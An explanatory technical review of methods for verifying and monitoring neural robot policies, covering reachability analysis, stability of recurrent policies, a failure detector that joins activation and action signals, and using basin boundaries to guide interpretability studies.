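| True range | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early tools often produced regions that were much too large. Newer tools use two improvements, both of which appear in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). Its algorithm passes linear bounds through the policy and the environment together, which preserves the connections between one time step and the next. Where the result is too loose, the algorithm splits the states or fixes whether a particular unit is on, handling many of these cases in parallel on graphics processors.

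*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) handles nonlinear environments by breaking each equation into simple functions, such as a sine or a logarithm, and enclosing each one between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. If none of the trajectories these bounds allow fails, no real trajectory does either. A failure found this way may not be real, because the bounds can also allow trajectories that are impossible in the real system.

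### Working backwards from a failure

Calculating forwards can fail when trajectories split. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. A single convex region that contains both routes also contains the obstacle, so the analysis can't show that the robot is safe.

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, start from the obstacle instead and look for every state from which the policy would drive the robot into it. They first ignore the network and find the states from which some permitted action would hit the obstacle. They then bound what the network can output on those states and discard those from which no output within the bounds leads to a collision. If none of the robot's starting states remain, the robot is safe. They used this method to prove that a simplified ground robot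 avoids an obstacle in a case where forward tools failed.

The same idea can put limits on a basin. The policy is certain to reach the goal in a given time from any starting state where every action within the bounds leads there, and certain not to if none of those actions does. The basin's boundary for that time limit lies between these two sets of states. However, the method of Rober and colleagues requires a linear environment, and its bounds get looser with each step backwards. A second round of calculation reduced this excess by up to 88 per cent.

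### How large a system the bounds can handle

The difficulty comes from units that could be either on or off. If there are 20 such units at each step, ten steps allow up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, combinations. A tool can't examine all of these separately, but it can examine some and cover the rest with looser bounds.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still called scalability "the central obstacle". They write that the best tools can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous systems, although their own method improves significantly on earlier ones. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), most tools work forwards because backward analysis has scaled even less well. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the two directions and reports better performance than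 earlier methods.

A model like π0.5, which has 3.6 billion parameters and acts on camera images, is therefore far beyond what existing tools can analyze this way. Even with a much faster tool, an analyst would still need equations that describe how every state of the room appears to the camera.

### When the policy has a memory

For recurrent networks, work on the geometry of hidden states goes back at least to David Sussillo and Omri Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2013). They held a network's input constant and searched from many starting points for hidden states that barely changed, by minimising the hidden state's speed. They then approximated the network near each of these states with a linear function. In a network trained to remember three bits, they found eight attractors, one for each possible memory, with saddles between them that guided transitions between memories.

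A policy's input doesn't stay constant, because its actions change what it sees next. Holding the input still can therefore give the wrong answer about stability. Let s be the environment's state and h the policy's memory, and suppose that

s → 0.9s + 0.5h, h → 0.5s + 0.9h

The memory h and the environment state s each seem stable alone, because either one shrinks by a tenth at every step when the other is held at 0. But if both start at 1, they grow to 1.4, then 1.96, and keep growing. The joint system has eigenvalues 1.4 and 0.4, so the state where both are zero is a saddle. An analyst who studied only the network's memory, or only the environment with the memory frozen, would have mistaken it for an attractor.

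The joint state (s, h) that Li and colleagues used avoids this mistake, and both of the weight-based methods can in principle use it. Zhang and Xu (2026) use it for reachability in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*. They model the environment as a second recurrent network, connect it to the policy, and follow the hidden states of both. Their method can calculate exactly which states are reachable from a given set and which states lead into it. To save time, the user can limit how many undecided units the method treats exactly, and it uses looser bounds for the rest.

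The guarantee covers the network that stands in for the environment, so any error in that network also affects the result. The guarantee also rests on the assumption that every hidden state starts at zero. A policy that carries its memory from one episode to the next, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, would need a set of starting memories as well as starting positions.

### Joining two alarms

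For large robot policies, combining warning signals is much easier than proving anything about the flow. *VLA-FAIL* uses one signal from the activations and one from the actions. Unlike SAFE and ActProbe, it needs no recorded failures.

The activation signal measures how unusual the policy's last-layer features are. For each position in the action chunk, the detector stores the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features on the training data. If f is the current feature vector, its squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

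(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. The score is the largest value over all positions in the chunk. These policies turn random noise into actions, and the noise also affects the features, so the detector always uses the same noise.

The action signal is the disagreement between successive chunks, as in STAC-Single, divided by how far the robot plans to move. A 1-centimetre disagreement therefore counts ten times as much during a 2-centimetre movement as during a 20-centimetre one. The detector averages this signal over time, because a robot may change its plan once for a good reason. It raises an alarm when either signal crosses its threshold.

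The paper tested two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the LIBERO simulations. The table shows averages. Accuracy is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives a score equal to the share of runs that fail. Lateness combines precision with the time taken to detect a failure, and lower is better.

| Policy and tests | Accuracy: actions | Accuracy: features | Accuracy: joined | Lateness: actions | Lateness: features | Lateness: joined |
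|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, real robot | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| π0.5, real robot | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The action signal alone is the most accurate of the three in every row. Joining the signals detects X-VLA's failures earlier but brings no clear benefit for π0.5. The paper concludes that only the joined alarm is reliable across tasks. The joined alarm is more consistent and avoids the worst results of each signal, but the action signal is the better single detector for average accuracy.

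Part of the problem may be how the scores were combined. For these figures, the paper ranks the runs by each signal and weights both rankings equally, even where one signal is much weaker. It acknowledges that this isn't optimal.

### Which failures each alarm catches

The two signals catch different failures. On one real task, Stack T, the action alarm detected 35 per cent of π0.5's failures, the feature alarm 53 per cent and the joined alarm 66 per cent, all without false alarms. These figures imply that 13 per cent of the failures set off only the action alarm, 31 per cent only the feature alarm, and 22 per cent both. On another task, Drawer, adding the action alarm to the feature alarm raised the share of failures detected from 61 to 69 per cent but lowered precision from 73 to 52 per cent.

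(Some of the corresponding figures for simulation can't be right as described. With X-VLA on the longest tasks, the feature alarm caught every failure and the joined alarm only 74 per cent. An alarm that goes off whenever either signal does can't catch fewer failures than one of them alone, unless the thresholds changed.)

The action signal works best when the robot makes fast, jerky movements. The feature signal tends to do better when the robot keeps retrying the same action or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the situation. Both signals can miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores its instructions, because its features and actions may both look normal.

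Using one mean and covariance for the whole chunk, instead of a separate pair for each position, lowered the feature signal's accuracy for X-VLA on a kitchen task from 1.00 to 0.67. Removing the adjustment for speed raised the action signal's lateness for X-VLA on one group of simulated tasks from 0.28 to 0.38. The complete detector adds only 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136 and 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77.

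*VLA-FAIL* also compared the joined alarm with RAPT, a detector that predicts the robot's next positions from its earlier positions and actions. This is closer to reading the flow than comparing action chunks is. On the four tasks with published results, RAPT averaged 0.85 for X-VLA and 0.76 for π0.5, against 0.97 and 0.79 for the joined alarm. RAPT was slightly more accurate on the Drawer task with both policies, so adding a third signal based on the robot's movements might help, but the paper didn't test that combination.

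### Using a boundary to choose where to patch

An alarm doesn't explain a failure, even when it uses both kinds of signal. To explain one, an analyst could use basin boundaries to choose where to look inside the network. Bisection produces two nearly identical starting states, one that leads to success and one that leads to failure. The analyst could then copy activations from one run into the other and see which ones change the outcome. This would avoid a problem Aghzal and colleagues had with web agents, whose matched runs soon ended up on different pages.

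But a boundary isn't always a place where the policy makes a decision. On the line with attractors at −1 and 1, suppose one run starts at 0.01 and another at −0.01. If the first run uses the network's output at −0.01 for one step, its state moves to 0.009 instead of 0.011 and still ends up at 1. The policy's output doesn't change abruptly at 0, and the two runs separate only because small movements add up. In the maze, by contrast, the mouse has to turn towards either the cheese or the corner, so changing one action can send it along the other route.

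The analyst should first compare the policy's actions on the two sides of the boundary. A sudden change in action suggests a switch in the policy, which patching could help explain. If the actions are almost the same, the cause is more likely to be gradual or lie in the environment, like the hill in Mountain Car. Very close to a boundary, even a meaningless change can alter the outcome, so the analyst should also compare each patch with random changes of the same size.

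Researchers have tried parts of this, but none of the three studies described here calculated a policy's basin boundary in its environment and then patched activations on either side of it. Mini and colleagues patched activations at the square where the two routes split, but located that square from the maze's layout. Dabholkar and Barak used a learned boundary to find a small push that would flip a network's memory, but that network wasn't controlling anything. Taufeeque and colleagues found cycles in the Sokoban player's movements and then used probes to examine its plan during them.

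### Using activations to choose where to start

Internal features could in turn suggest starts for new rollouts. Random sampling needs about three million rollouts to find a basin that covers a millionth of the starts, but reading the policy's activations at a starting state takes only one pass through the network. At 78 milliseconds per pass, π0.5 could process three million starts in about 65 hours, not counting the time to produce the images. If the failing starts were all among the 0.1 per cent with the most unusual activations, the analyst would need only 3,000 rollouts, which would take a little over eight hours at ten seconds each.

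This saving depends on how well the score identifies starts that lead to failure. Such a start may not activate unusual features until much later in the run, and unusual features can be harmless. The random pool would also contain only about three starts from the failing basin, so even a few misses could leave the failure undetected. An analyst could instead search for inputs that activate a suspicious feature, but some of those inputs might be impossible in the real environment.

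Remman and Lekkas came close to this approach when they used clusters of activations to find starting points from which the Mountain Car policy wasted time. But they chose among runs they had already recorded and didn't look for starting points that sampling had missed. Any test of the idea should also include a search that doesn't use the internals, such as the comparison with a second agent that He and colleagues used to find weak starting points.

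### Explaining an agent's failure at several levels

Choosing which state or part of the network to examine is harder for language-model agents. Aghzal and colleagues propose explaining these agents' failures at several levels. If an agent names a search box that doesn't exist, the explanation could cover the activations just before it names the box, the layout of the list of actions, the earlier steps in its record, and the program that decides how much of that record to keep.

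A researcher can test each of these levels separately by steering the activations, reformatting the list, editing the history or changing the program, and then counting how many invented actions remain. Steering worked less well in the web-agent study after the list's layout changed, so attributing a fixed share of the invented actions to each level would be misleading.

Testing the levels in combination would show such dependencies. Two versions of each of the four levels make 16 combinations, and each has to be run many times. To keep the runs comparable, a researcher can save the agent's record and the web page just before the failure and start every run from there. The results would show which changes prevent that failure, but not whether the agent goes on to finish its task.
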